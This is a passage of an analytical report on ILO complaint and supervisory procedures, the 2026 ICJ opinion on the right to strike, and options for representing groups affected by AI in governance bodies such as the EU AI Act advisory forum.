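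The unions had clear leverage over the agenda. Without their representation and the delegates' complaint, Qatar would not have had a complaint before the Governing Body or a deadline to meet. How much they contributed to the reforms is less certain, because journalists and human rights groups were also exposing conditions on the building sites, and hosting the World Cup gave Qatar a reason to protect its reputation. In June 2017 several of its neighbours cut off trade and travel, which gave it another reason to seek goodwill abroad.

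Closing the case on the strength of promises was a gamble. An inquiry might have produced a fuller public record and firmer demands, but Qatar might then have refused to cooperate, as Myanmar did in the 1990s. The laws of 2018 to 2021 suggest that the gamble partly succeeded. Unions may hope for something similar in Saudi Arabia, which will host the 2034 World Cup. An Article 26 complaint about forced labour, wages and discrimination there was before the Governing Body in 2025–26.

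### What happens when a government says no

Qatar and Myanmar's junta both faced complaints from worker delegates, but Qatar cared more about its reputation abroad. The ILO cannot fine a state, suspend a ministry's decision or compensate a worker. If a government does not care about its reputation, the pressure has to come from parties that can withhold something it wants, such as a trading partner that can raise tariffs or a clothing company that can move its orders elsewhere.

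Non-state groups contribute most at the start of the process. Governments can also file complaints against one another, but they have diplomatic and commercial reasons not to, and a country that accuses another may be accused in return. If only governments could complain, the Qatar case might never have started. Foreign delegates' right to complain is particularly useful to people who have no organisation of their own, as in Qatar, or whose organisation has been driven underground or abroad.

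Only workers' and employers' organisations have this right, however, so the jobseekers in the invented example would need a union to take up their case. A women's rights group could give the union its evidence but could not make an Article 24 representation itself. Amsterdam's welfare applicants would have been even worse placed, because a dispute over their benefits might not fall under a convention that a union had reason to invoke.

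The ILO also has no direct authority over companies. If a private supplier had built the employment service's software and refused to reveal how it worked, the experts could address only the government. The government would then have to either obtain the information under its own law or stop using the product. A state with competent inspectors and courts could do this, but one that depended on the supplier might struggle, even if it fully accepted the experts' criticism.

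The same dependence limits Article 33. Most countries would give up relatively little by answering a call to review their relations with Myanmar, but countries that rely on foreign AI services might hesitate to act against the supplier's home country.

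## What happened when employers disputed the supervisors' authority?

Supervision at the ILO also depends on the employers and workers who help to run it. In June 2012 the two groups disagreed, and the Conference Committee, which questions governments about violations each year, heard no cases. The employers objected to the Committee of Experts' comments on strikes under Convention No. 87, on freedom of association. They thought the experts had added a right to strike to the treaty without the authority to do so. The dispute went to the International Court of Justice, which answered part of it in May 2026.

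### A right the treaty does not mention

Convention No. 87 dates from 1948 and does not explicitly mention strikes. Article 3 gives workers' and employers' organisations the right to organise their activities and draw up their programmes. Under Article 10, their purpose is to further and defend the interests of workers or employers. The legal question is whether the protected activities include strikes. If they do, a state that has ratified the convention breaches it by banning all strikes.

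The supervisory bodies came to this view gradually, as the International Court of Justice recounts. In a 1952 case about Jamaica, the Committee on Freedom of Association called the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights but did not connect it with Convention No. 87. In 1959 the Committee of Experts saw "a possibility" that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention. By 1983 it considered a general ban incompatible with the principles of freedom of association, and in 1992 it wrote that the right in Article 3 "includes recourse to strikes". Five commissions of inquiry reached the same conclusion between 1971 and 2023.

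Each statement went a little further than the one before. Employers could therefore see the committee of experts as gradually making new law, while workers could see it as working out what the treaty had always implied.

### The year without a list

In 2012, the experts restated their view of strikes in a survey of national law and practice. The employers then called the experts' comments illegitimate and refused to discuss any case that concerned Convention No. 87 or referred to a right to strike. The workers strongly disagreed. Both groups must accept the list of cases, so no list was adopted, and even governments accused of violations unrelated to strikes escaped questioning.

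The Conference Committee later went back to hearing cases, but from 2012 until at least the Court's opinion it left the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention No. 87. The employers achieved this without winning a vote or changing a rule. The Committee of Experts kept raising the subject in its comments. In 2022, for example, it asked Kiribati to amend its law on strikes, and Kiribati replied that it had done so. But a government that ignored such a comment no longer risked having the Conference Committee publicly endorse the comment.

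Years of talks followed. In 2013 the employers asked for the experts' reports to carry a caveat saying that the ILO's tripartite bodies had not approved the experts' views and that these views were not binding. In 2014 the experts described their opinions as non-binding, and the Governing Body welcomed the statement by consensus. But the experts added that they had to determine what a convention meant to check whether states were applying it.

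In February 2015 the governments on the Governing Body declared that freedom of association could not be fully realised without a right to strike. The passage the Court quotes from their declaration does not mention Convention No. 87. Wolters Kluwer describes a so-called joint agreement that also left the legal question open.

### Should experts or negotiators decide?

*Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue to Define the Scope*, a statement by the International Organisation of Employers, acknowledges the right to strike and asks for its limits to be settled through social dialogue, meaning negotiation among governments, employers and workers. The employers wanted the Conference to adopt a new standard on strikes. Such a standard could have answered detailed questions that Convention No. 87 does not, such as how much notice a union must give.

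The employers' objection to the experts' role is serious. If 20 jurists can later read into a convention a right that the negotiators did not put there, a group's vote on the text protects the group less than it thought, and the group has reason to reject any loosely worded treaty. The drafting record gives the employers some support. In 1948 the Office reported that several governments had stressed, "justifiably it would appear", that the convention concerned freedom of association and not the right to strike.

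The workers replied that the right to strike is inherent in freedom of association, since a union that cannot stop work has little to bargain with. They also had a practical reason to resist a new standard, which would have started with no ratifications while No. 87 had more than 150. They would also have had to bargain for a right they believed they already held.

OnLabor's *From the Shop Floor to World Court* argues that the employers had accepted the right to strike under Convention No. 87 for decades, disputing only its exact scope, and denied it in 2012 because the experts' views were gaining influence elsewhere. National high courts and regional human rights courts had begun to rely on those views, which were also appearing in trade agreements and rules for multinational companies.

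The accusation is only partly fair. The Court's history shows that employers had questioned both the right and the experts' authority since 1989, so they did not suddenly change their minds in 2012. If OnLabor is right about their motive, their complaint is also easier to understand. An expert opinion that is not binding in Geneva can still have consequences when a judge in Strasbourg relies on it, and employers have no vote on what the experts write.

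### Two rival requests

The ILO constitution provides that any dispute over the meaning of a convention "shall be referred for decision" to the International Court of Justice. On 12 July 2023, the workers' group asked the Governing Body to use this clause. ILO's *The Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2023), the file the Office prepared for the Court, records that 36 governments supported the request. They were Iceland, Norway, the members of the European Union, and seven countries in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, including Brazil and South Africa.

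The employers protested that the workers had bypassed the standard procedure for setting the agenda. But the Governing Body's rules require its chairperson to call a special meeting if 12 worker members ask for one in writing, and all 14 did. The employers then used the same rules to get a meeting on their own proposal to submit a new standard on strikes to the June 2024 Conference.

On 10 November 2023 the Governing Body voted by 33 to 21, with two abstentions, to refer the dispute to the Court. If the employers and workers each voted as a bloc, their votes cancelled out and the governments decided the matter by 19 votes to 7. The next day the Governing Body turned down the employers' proposal for 2024 and agreed to consider what to do once the Court had answered.

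The workers originally also wanted to ask whether the Committee of Experts was competent to find a right to strike in No. 87 and to specify its limits. The Governing Body dropped this question from the final text. It was arguably the more important one, because the employers cared at least as much about who defines the right as about whether it exists. IOE nevertheless describes the vote as a decision to ask the Court whether the experts' guidance could be the only legitimate guidance on strikes, which is much closer to the dropped question.

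In 2013 the employers argued that the experts could not interpret conventions because the constitution gave that task to the Court. Ten years later they opposed asking the Court. The two positions are compatible, because the employers could argue that only the Court may interpret an old treaty but that negotiating a new one would be better.

Employers and workers argued their own cases in The Hague. The Court invited six organisations with consultative status at the ILO, including the International Organisation of Employers and ITUC. These two spoke before any state did at the hearings in October 2025. One participant urged the judges to decline the case because they would be deciding a dispute between employers and workers without both sides' consent. The Court answered that the ILO constitution allows a referral before the ILO has exhausted its internal procedures, and that the groups had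 in any case made sustained efforts to settle the matter.

### How the Court reached its answer

On 21 May 2026 the Court advised, by ten votes to four, that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. It followed the customary rules for interpreting treaties, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, judges start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also consider what the parties later agreed and other international law that applies between them. They use drafting records as a supplementary source, to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity.

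The Court began by reading the word "activities" in Article 3 broadly, as any action an organisation takes to pursue its aims, and saw no reason to exclude strikes. The convention requires unions to respect the law of the land and lets each state decide how far the guarantees apply to its army and police, but it contains no exception for strikes. Its purpose is to protect freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions, and the Court considered strikes one of the main tools workers use for this.

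The judges then asked whether the states that had ratified No. 87 had since agreed on its meaning. A significant majority had accepted the supervisory bodies' view, but several states had challenged it over the years, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland opposed it in this case. The Court therefore found no agreement among the parties as a whole, which was a point in the employers' favour.

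The Court found a common understanding in another way. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, expressly protects the right to strike, and all but eight of the states bound by No. 87 have joined it. A companion covenant on civil and political rights protects freedom of association, and the committee that monitors it has long held that this includes strikes. Only four states bound by No. 87 belong to neither covenant, and the Court found signs that all four accept the right to strike.

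This step is less convincing than the reading of Article 3. The drafters of the 1966 covenant may have mentioned strikes because they doubted that freedom of association covered them. A state can also accept a right in one treaty without thinking that an older treaty contains it.

The Court turned last to the supplementary sources and called the drafting history inconclusive. In 1947 the American Federation of Labor had proposed asking how far the law protected the right to strike, but the questionnaire that governments later answered covered only strikes by public officials. Most governments confined their replies to officials, so the Court did not treat them as a rejection of the right in general. Even so, the Office's 1948 remark used broader terms, and the Netherlands and Norway had wanted to keep the whole subject of strikes out. The record probably leans towards the employers, but it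 does not show that the negotiators agreed to deny strikes protection when they left them out of the text.

Some participants argued that drafting records deserve extra weight at the ILO because they show what three groups bargained over, but the Court disagreed. The ILO's ban on reservations protects the wording of a convention but not the minutes of the negotiations, so a group that wants a concession to last should get it written into the convention.

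Finally, the Court gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, a phrase it had used in 2010 about the UN Human Rights Committee. It said it was not obliged to follow those views, and it cited them only to confirm a conclusion it had already reached. Even so, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*, the phrase is likely to strengthen the committees' influence on other courts.

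### What divided the judges

Judges Peter Tomka, Xue Hanqin, Abraham and Hmoud dissented. Tomka thought that No. 87 protected the "formation, autonomy and internal administration" of organisations, but not particular forms of economic action such as strikes. Xue called the opinion "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation", according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). She wanted the Court to concentrate on the text and the drafting history.

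According to the international lawyer Julia Emtseva's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Tomka accused the majority of cherry-picking from the drafting record. He also argued that the Court, by giving the supervisory bodies great weight, had implicitly answered the question of the experts' authority, which the Governing Body had dropped.

He was partly right. The Court did not say that the experts may define the right to strike or that anyone must obey them. But the employers had asked for the experts' reports to carry a label saying the reports were not authoritative, and the Court's phrase will make such a label harder to justify.

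Judge Bhandari, who voted with the majority, would have given the supervisory bodies only "due weight", assessed case by case. He thought the stronger phrase suited human rights committees with a quasi-judicial role better than the ILO's tripartite system. His point fits the Committee on Freedom of Association, which has government, employer and worker members, better than the Committee of Experts, which has no such members.

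Judge Cleveland made the workers' argument most bluntly: "Workers do not form organizations to play cards." This is a strong reason to protect strikes, but it would not satisfy Tomka or Xue, who asked what states had agreed to in 1948.

### After the opinion

The Court did not define the content of the right to strike, its scope or the conditions for using it. For example, the opinion does not settle whether a country that allows strikes would violate Convention No. 87 by requiring 30 days' notice or by banning strikes in hospitals and air traffic control. Participants in the case had named several bodies that might decide such questions, including national legislatures, the Conference, the supervisory bodies and a special ILO tribunal, but the Court declined to choose among them.

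Emtseva concludes that the workers won a symbolic victory and that the employers can keep contesting the experts' authority, but "symbolic" seems too weak. An employer group that refuses to discuss a total ban on strikes can no longer plausibly argue that Convention No. 87 has nothing to do with strikes. It can still object whenever the experts limit how much strike notice can be required.

Advisory opinions are not binding in themselves, but the workers have a good argument that this one settles the point inside the ILO, because the organisation's constitution uses the words "for decision". ITUC expects the supervisory system to resume its work on strikes in full, according to *ITUC welcomes ICJ confirmation that the right to strike is protected* (2026), a statement published by the Finnish union confederation STTK.

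The Governing Body was due to discuss the follow-up in November 2026, but no decision on the right to strike appears to have become public by early December. At its November meeting, it re-elected Gilbert Houngbo as the ILO's Director-General with 51 of 56 votes, according to Observador's *Houngbo reeleito para segundo mandato na OIT após retirada de Yolanda Díaz* (2026). At least nine of the 14 employers must have voted for him, so the groups could still agree on who should run the organisation. The Conference Committee's next session, in June 2027, will show whether the employers let the Committee mention strikes again in its conclusions on Convention No. 87.

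### The next disputed treaty

Convention No. 193 on platform work could produce a similar dispute once states ratify it. It requires "appropriate human involvement" when a platform reviews an automated decision to close a worker's account. The Committee of Experts might conclude that the human reviewer must be able to reverse the decision. Employers could object that the Conference never agreed to this, and refuse to put any platform case on the list. A court that followed the 2026 opinion would start with the treaty's words and purpose, and might give great weight to the experts' view if they had held it consistently.

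Either group can block a list, but the workers usually have more to lose when the hearings stop. They send the experts far more comments than the employers do. The governments under criticism lose nothing and may be relieved to avoid a hearing.

A body that oversees AI could limit this danger with a fallback rule. If companies and affected groups failed to agree on a list by a fixed date, hearings would go ahead on the cases that independent experts considered most serious. Both sides could still influence the list, but neither could cancel the hearings by refusing to negotiate.

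Referring disputes to a court is harder to get right. The ILO has had a clause allowing this since 1919 but has used it only twice to settle the meaning of a convention, first in 1932 over women's night work and again after the breakdown in 2012. The second referral came 11 years after the breakdown, partly because the workers could force a meeting but needed governments' votes to send the case. The Court then took two and a half years to answer, although the request was marked urgent. A company could replace a disputed AI system several times in that period.

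The ILO constitution also provides for an in-house tribunal to interpret conventions, which might be faster, but the ILO has never used it. Neither a tribunal nor the International Court of Justice could make the employers agree to a list of cases. If they rejected the ruling, the Conference Committee could again have no agreed list, as in 2012.

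## Who could speak for the people AI systems affect?

If companies and affected groups had to agree on a list of cases, somebody would have to negotiate for the affected groups. Since 1919, the ILO has had each government choose a workers' delegate in agreement with the "most representative" organisations. But the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the ILO's first constitution, did not define "representative". By 1921 the largest Dutch union federation was protesting that the government had given the seat to a rival's candidate.

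### The Dutch delegate

The Dutch labour minister invited five union organisations to agree on a delegate to the first Conference, in 1919. One declined, and three were willing to propose a joint candidate, but the largest, the Netherlands Confederation of Trades Unions, considered itself entitled to name the delegate. The minister chose a delegate from the Confederation for the first two Conferences, then in 1921 nominated the candidate of the other three organisations. The Conference admitted him but asked for a legal opinion on the nomination, which became the first advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

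The Court sided with the Dutch government in July 1922. The registry's summary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders* (2012), gives the Court's reasons. The treaty refers to organisations in the plural, and the largest is not necessarily the most representative. The three smaller organisations together had more members than the Confederation. Governments should ideally reach agreement with every important organisation, but they seldom can, so they must do their best to get the agreement that best represents the country's workers.

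This leaves a government considerable discretion. Suppose four federations have 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of a country's union members. The three smaller ones together have 60%, so the government could nominate their candidate. But the largest and smallest together have 55%, so it could also defend nominating theirs. The government can choose the majority it prefers, and because there is only one seat, the federations left out have no delegate of their own.

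Employers in the European Union had a similar quarrel in the 1990s. UEAPME, an association of small businesses, went to court because the main employers' federation and the unions had negotiated rules on parental leave without it. The court ruled that the EU institutions had to check whether the negotiators were representative enough, but it found that the negotiators were, so UEAPME lost. UEAPME then reached a cooperation agreement with the main federation that brought it into later talks.

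### When the ILO refuses a delegate

A tripartite Credentials Committee examines complaints about nominations to the Conference. It handles many complaints, but according to La Hovary, the only nominations that had been invalidated by 2015 were those of Myanmar's worker delegate.

The ILO has admitted other delegates who were not independent. Fascist governments sent worker delegates from countries without free unions, and communist governments sent employer delegates from countries without private employers. Most of the employers' group refused to elect those employer delegates to the Governing Body. But insisting on independence would have shut out delegates from much of the world, and the ILO preferred to keep every country inside. Since 2005 the Credentials Committee has had milder options than exclusion. It can refer a complaint to the Committee on Freedom of Association or ask a government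 to report back on repeated violations.

Myanmar's 2021 coup tested the system again, when the junta and the rival National Unity Government both sought to represent the country at the ILO. The National Unity Government's deputy labour minister said its delegation included an independent employer and the country's union confederation, according to Myanmar Now's *ILO deliberation on who represents Myanmar*. The ILO rejected the junta's credentials two years running, according to IUF, a global federation of food and farm workers' unions.

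Most disputes are less dramatic. In 2025 the Malaysian Trades Union Congress complained that the national delegation included 40 government officials and eight employer representatives but, for the first time, nobody from the Congress. Newswav's *MTUC claims it was excluded from ILC Conference, former sec-gen clarifies* reports that a former secretary-general disputed its account. An outsider would struggle to tell who was right, and the committee often has to judge such internal quarrels during the two-week Conference.

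### How many workers do unions represent?

The Permanent Court held that a worker delegate represents all the workers of a country, including those outside unions, who are the great majority in many countries. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, about 15% of employees belong to a union, half the share in 1985, and OECD figures for individual countries range from under 5% in Colombia to 90% in Iceland. Membership also differs by sector. In 2024, 41.3% of public-sector employees belonged to a union but only 10.1% of private-sector employees, according to OECD (2025). Civil servants assessed by an AI system are therefore much more likely to be unionised than shop assistants scheduled by one.

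These percentages count only employees, so they leave out self-employed couriers. They also provide little information about informal work, which in practice lacks the protection of labour law or social insurance. The ILO's *2025年全球社会正义状况报告* (2025), a report on the state of social justice, puts 58% of the world's workers in informal employment.

Low union membership is not always the workers' choice. The United Nations' *Decent work and economic growth* scores countries' respect for union rights from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). The global score was 4.83 in 2024, about 6% worse than in 2015. ITUC's *Global Rights Index 2026* reports that fewer governments now consult unions in good faith before changing labour laws, and that more employers and authorities use technology to monitor and silence workers. ITUC is a party to these disputes, but the UN's figures also show that respect for union rights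 has declined.

A union with few members can win rules that help non-members too. Convention No. 193, for example, covers platform workers who have never joined a union. But a union leader answers to the members who elect her when she chooses priorities, and non-members cannot vote her out if she trades away what they need most.

### Domestic workers, couriers and data labellers

Some workers whom unions once overlooked have gained influence at the ILO without a constituency of their own. Domestic workers' associations took part in the debates that led to Convention No. 189 in 2011. In June 2025 the International Domestic Workers Federation became a full member of the Council of Global Unions, which brings together the main international union bodies. The Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy that urges other donors to fund workers' groups, calls this a "monumental shift" because people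 had long dismissed domestic work as not real work.

Platform workers took a similar route. Unions and workers' associations campaigned for more than ten years to get a platform convention onto the ILO's agenda, against objections from technology companies. ITUC, the American labour group Solidarity Center and a network of labour lawyers then helped drivers, couriers and data labellers prepare for the negotiations. This let data labellers, who sort and mark the material AI systems learn from, press governments directly as well as through the workers' group. They belong to a workforce that IndustriALL's *Workers’ rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026) estimates at more than 150 million people.

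The Ford Foundation acknowledges that the arrangement has drawbacks. Established unions often speak for informal workers and may dilute their demands. Most labour laws also give self-employed people no right to bargain collectively, so they may be able to cite an international treaty but have nobody in their own country who is required to negotiate with them.

It also depends on whether unions will let newcomers in. Domestic workers and data labellers are workers, so unions can gain members and moral authority by supporting them. Patients and benefit claimants offer a union much less, and the ILO's existing groups have resisted sharing their place with other organisations. In the 1920s Albert Thomas, the first Director-General, tried to give cooperatives a formal role. In 1999 a later Director-General, Juan Somavia, proposed closer links with civil society. Employers and workers responded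 with a joint resolution in 2002, insisting that the Office consult the three existing groups about which outside organisations it worked with.

Their reasons were not all selfish. As La Hovary notes, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) are not always representative or independent, some do not last long, and there are so many that choosing among them would not be simple. Even so, 462 representatives of international NGOs attended the 2014 Conference, though none had a vote in that capacity. Many came from bodies close to the employers or the unions.

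### Seven groups that AI affects

People can choose a representative only if they are organised, or at least know that they are affected. They also need enough interests in common for one person to speak for them. The groups affected by AI differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions. The table gives rough judgements about typical cases, which vary by country.

| Group | Organised? | Aware of the system? | A likely conflict within the group |
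|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Often in public services, seldom in private firms | Usually, but not of how it scores them | Permanent staff and agency workers |
| Data workers | In a few young unions and associations | Yes, though not always of who the final client is | Those who want higher pay and those who fear losing the contract |
| Benefit claimants | Weakly, mostly through advocacy groups | Rarely, unless the authority tells them | Claimants whom a bias correction helps and those whom it harms |
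| Patients | By disease, through charities | Seldom | Those who fear a missed diagnosis and those who fear needless treatment |
| People subject to policing | Hardly at all | Rarely, since police may keep methods secret | People whom police stop and neighbours who want more patrols |
| Artists | Well in film, poorly in illustration | Usually, but not of which works a developer used | Those who want to sell licences and those who want to refuse |
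| Chatbot users | Hardly at all | They know that they use it, but may not notice its influence | Adults who want fewer restrictions and parents who want more |

Employees and film workers could already send representatives to a tripartite body. Hollywood's writers and actors have unions strong enough to strike, as they did in 2023, partly over AI. People whom the police flag are much harder to organize. A man whom officers keep stopping may never learn that software picked out his street, in which case he has no reason to join a campaign against it. Even if he does learn, he may not want to identify himself publicly as a suspect.

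Patients do have organisations, but these form around particular illnesses. A diabetes charity may know very little about software that decides which patients a hospital sees first. Patients also have conflicting interests in how such software ranks them. If a hospital has 100 appointments and a change to the ranking moves ten people onto the list, ten others drop off it. Someone representing all patients would have to take sides or keep to matters on which they all agree, such as a right to know how the ranking works.

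Smart Check divided Amsterdam's welfare applicants in the same way. After the analysts corrected its bias against non-Western nationals, it treated women and Dutch nationals more harshly. An applicant from Morocco and one from Amsterdam might both have opposed the model, but they would have disagreed about whether the correction improved it.

A union could not have spoken for them either. Its members, the caseworkers, had an interest in having humans keep making the selection, although their own choices were biased too. People also belong to several groups at once. La Hovary cites Maupain's remark that a worker may also be a consumer and, through her pension, a shareholder, with conflicting interests. A caseworker could also be a hospital patient and use a chatbot. A council with one seat for each of the seven groups would then represent her three times and some of her neighbours not at all.

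### Bodies that seat groups other than unions

Some international bodies have given seats to people whom no union represents. UNAIDS, the United Nations' joint programme on HIV, has included NGOs on its board since the 1990s, including organisations of people living with HIV. As of 2025, the board had 22 voting member states and five non-voting NGO delegates, one from each of five regions. The NGO delegates can speak and present their own reports, but they cannot block a decision in a formal vote.

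The board prefers to decide by consensus, which gives a persuasive delegate a chance to influence decisions but makes her influence hard to measure. If a decision contains a sentence the NGOs wanted, a sympathetic government may have wanted it too. AIDS activists had been demanding a part in decisions about their treatment since the early 1980s, and the NGOs' seats are probably better evidence of what that movement had already achieved than of what the delegates achieved afterwards.

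The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, goes further. Its board has 20 votes, split equally between a bloc of donor governments, companies and foundations and a second bloc. The second bloc has seven governments from developing countries, two NGO delegates and a delegate for communities living with the diseases. If the board cannot reach consensus, a motion needs the support of two-thirds of the members present in each bloc.

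When all ten members of the second bloc are present, a two-thirds majority takes seven votes. The seven governments can therefore pass a motion even if all three NGO and community delegates vote no. To block it, the three delegates need one government to vote with them or two to stay away. If two stay away, six of the eight members present must vote yes, and only five governments remain. Workers at the ILO need far more help, since at full attendance they must persuade 63 government delegates to vote with them to defeat a convention that the employers support.

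The community delegate had no vote at first but gained one a few years after the Fund began work in 2002, so at least in that case a seat led to more power. The Fund also requires the national committees that apply for its grants to include people living with or affected by the diseases. This gives them a say close to the clinics where the money is spent, which may matter more to them than three votes in Geneva.

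The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for certifying timber, gives an affected group a veto. Its members sit in economic, social and environmental chambers with equal voting weight, and a motion must win a majority in each. The social chamber, which includes unions, Indigenous organisations and charities, can therefore block a motion even if timber companies and environmentalists support it.

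Within each chamber, members from richer countries hold half the votes and members from poorer countries hold the other half. If the social chamber's members from poorer countries all vote no, supporters can get at most 50% of that chamber's votes, which is not a majority. An Indigenous organisation cannot block a proposal alone and must find allies among the unions and charities in its chamber.

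FSC standards require forest managers to obtain Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent to activities that affect their rights. This is a stronger right than anything in Convention No. 193. But the chambers decide only on general rules. Auditing firms paid by the forest owner decide whether to certify a particular forest, so a group with a veto over the standard can still fail to protect that forest. Greenpeace International gave up its membership in 2018 because it thought the system no longer protected forests reliably enough.

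The companies also have a veto, and a veto's value depends on what happens if nobody agrees. If a hospital may not use a diagnostic system until a board approves it, patients with a veto can keep the system out. But if the hospital may use any system that no rule forbids, the patients' veto doesn't help them, and the supplier can veto the rule they want. Affected groups therefore have reason to ask that systems require prior approval before they ask for a veto.

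### Elections, appointments and lotteries

The ILO fills the employer and worker seats on its Governing Body through election by organisations. Representatives chosen this way tend to be independent, provided that the organisations themselves are free. They usually know the subject, have staff to help them, and can remember the other side's past promises.

Accountability to ordinary members is weaker. A courier may elect a branch official, who helps choose a national leader, who becomes a delegate and votes for a member of the Governing Body. La Hovary quotes a complaint that some members of that body stay "well past their 'use by' date". A company that wants to win over a representative also knows years in advance whom to approach. Rival organisations can make this harder, as Ayres and Braithwaite argued, but only if they have a chance of taking the seat.

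Governments can appoint representatives for people who have no organisation. A ministry could choose a former benefit claimant with legal training, or a nurse who has cared for patients misjudged by software. It could also ensure that the representatives include women, migrants and disabled people. But it might choose people who agree with it or who are grateful for the appointment.

Governments manipulate representation, including that of employers. IOE's *112th Session of the ILO International Labour Conference* (2024) describes how the authorities in Sint Maarten, a Caribbean part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, had an official chamber set up a new employers' organisation. The existing organisation saw this as an attempt to push it aside. Nicaragua dissolved its main business federation and 18 member associations and confiscated their assets. IOE is the employers' own lobby, but its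 remedy would suit any group. It calls for governments to set clear, objective criteria for who counts as representative before they know who will meet them.

If representatives are selected at random, nobody controls who they are. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 ordinary members chosen by lot, recommended in 2017 that the country relax its near-total ban on abortion, and the following year about two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. Nobody can lobby the members before the draw, and they don't owe their places to any party or company. But they leave when the assembly ends, so nobody can vote them out for a bad decision, and they take what they have learned with them.

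A panel chosen from the whole population may include hardly anyone a system affects. Suppose one adult in a hundred has recently applied for welfare, and a city picks 100 adults at random to discuss a model for scoring applicants. On average the panel will include one applicant, and the chance that it includes none is about 37% (0.99^100). The panel could tell the city what the public would tolerate, but it might know no more than the city's staff about unannounced home visits.

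The city could instead choose the panel by lottery from the applicants, since it already has a list of the people the model would score. A lottery suits benefit claimants better than almost any other group. It would reach people who belong to no association, and the city could draw equal numbers from the groups that a bias correction might help or harm, so that both sides of that conflict were on the panel. An independent body would have to run the draw. Members would need pay, privacy and their own technical adviser, or the city could steer them through the experts it chose to brief them.

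A lottery could work alongside organisations. Advocacy groups could elect two or three experienced people to a council for several years, and panels of claimants drawn by lot could question them and decide whether they keep their seats. The elected members would supply the institutional memory and technical knowledge that a temporary panel lacks, and the panels would let claimants who have never joined an organisation remove those members.

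Even drawing a panel from a list of affected people could fail for people subject to policing. The police hold the list, may refuse to share it, and could frighten people by inviting them to a meeting about why they are on it. Defence lawyers and legal aid offices see many such cases and might have to speak for these people at first, but a lawyer who represents the accused does not represent the neighbours who want more patrols. Chatbot companies could draw a panel much more easily from their account holders, but a parent who worries about what a chatbot tells her son may not have an account.

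## What rights do affected groups have over AI deployment today?

Even a well-chosen representative of claimants or chatbot users can do little without rights over the AI systems that affect them. Governments have created or announced several bodies to oversee AI since 2024, but the seats they offer outside groups are mostly advisory. Employees in some countries have much stronger rights under workplace laws that predate today's AI systems.

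### The European Union's advisory forum

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets rules for others that it classes as high-risk, including many in hiring, welfare and policing. It also creates an advisory forum for the European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. *Article 67* of the Act requires the forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests.

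The European Commission chose 174 members for the forum from more than 700 applicants in civil society, academia and industry. They serve two-year terms. Five other bodies have permanent seats: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency and three organisations that write technical standards. The forum first met on 19 June 2026, according to FRA (2026).

ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts only 36 of the 174 as representing organisations registered as non-profits. ECNL, a European civil society organisation with a member on the forum, treats this fifth of the seats as the share held by groups that defend rights and the public interest. The true share could be lower, because trade associations can also register as non-profits, or higher if some academics take the same side. The forum had not settled its voting rules by early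 July, but if all 179 members could vote and a simple majority decided, the 36 would need 54 more votes.

The Commission finished selecting the advisory forum's members nine months after applications closed. The forum therefore missed the chance to comment on the guidelines about prohibited and high-risk systems that the Commission was preparing in the first half of 2026. The forum writes opinions when the Commission or the Board requests them. It must also publish an annual report (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). A member could use that report to complain that officials had ignored the forum, but not to halt a deployment.

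Under Article 90 of the Act, a separate scientific panel of independent experts has the right to send the Commission a formal alert about a general-purpose model that may pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can then investigate. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission. A union or patients' group on the forum has no equivalent right to raise an alarm about a system used on its members.

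### Canada, the United Nations and Australia

Workers have a much larger share of the seats on Canada's AI and Labour Advisory Council, which first met in September 2026. CUPE (2026), Canada's largest union, lists the members as 12 unions, two members of the government and Senator Hassan Yussuff, a former union leader. The council has no employer members, so it is not tripartite, and it can only advise.

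Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted to stay in regular contact with labour leaders after meeting them in the spring, according to BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*. He said he had met them to show "that we are developing our strategy with labour in mind". A government could hold such meetings without changing its strategy. At the advisory council's first meeting, CUPE asked for rights that a seat on the council does not provide. It wanted employers to notify and consult unions before introducing AI, and the law to forbid automated systems from making significant decisions about discipline and dismissal.

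Canada has a tripartite council, but it covers labour policy in general. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Government of Canada creates new Tripartite Advisory Council for Labour Policy* (2026) announced its launch in March. The council's advice to ministers is confidential and may include dissenting opinions, according to the Government of Canada's *Tripartite Advisory Council for Labour Policy* (2026). Confidentiality may make it easier for unions and employers to compromise, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether ministers took the advice. PIPSC, a union of public service professionals, complains that a separate committee that advises the government on AI includes only people from science and business.

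The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties. Unions and campaigners can speak at the Dialogue, but neither body can bind a state or a company.

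Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that its planned AI legislation would include mandatory protections and a regulator to enforce them. The ACTU, the national union confederation, says in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* that unions have campaigned for such protections since 2024 and want significant penalties for companies that break the rules. It is unclear whether unions or other affected groups will have seats on the regulator or a right to bring cases. An effective regulator could protect workers better than an advisory seat, even with no union on its board. But if it failed to act, unions without standing could do little except complain in public, which Ayres and Braithwaite's third player was meant to prevent.

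The table shows what each body offers to affected groups, as distinct from the powers it has itself.

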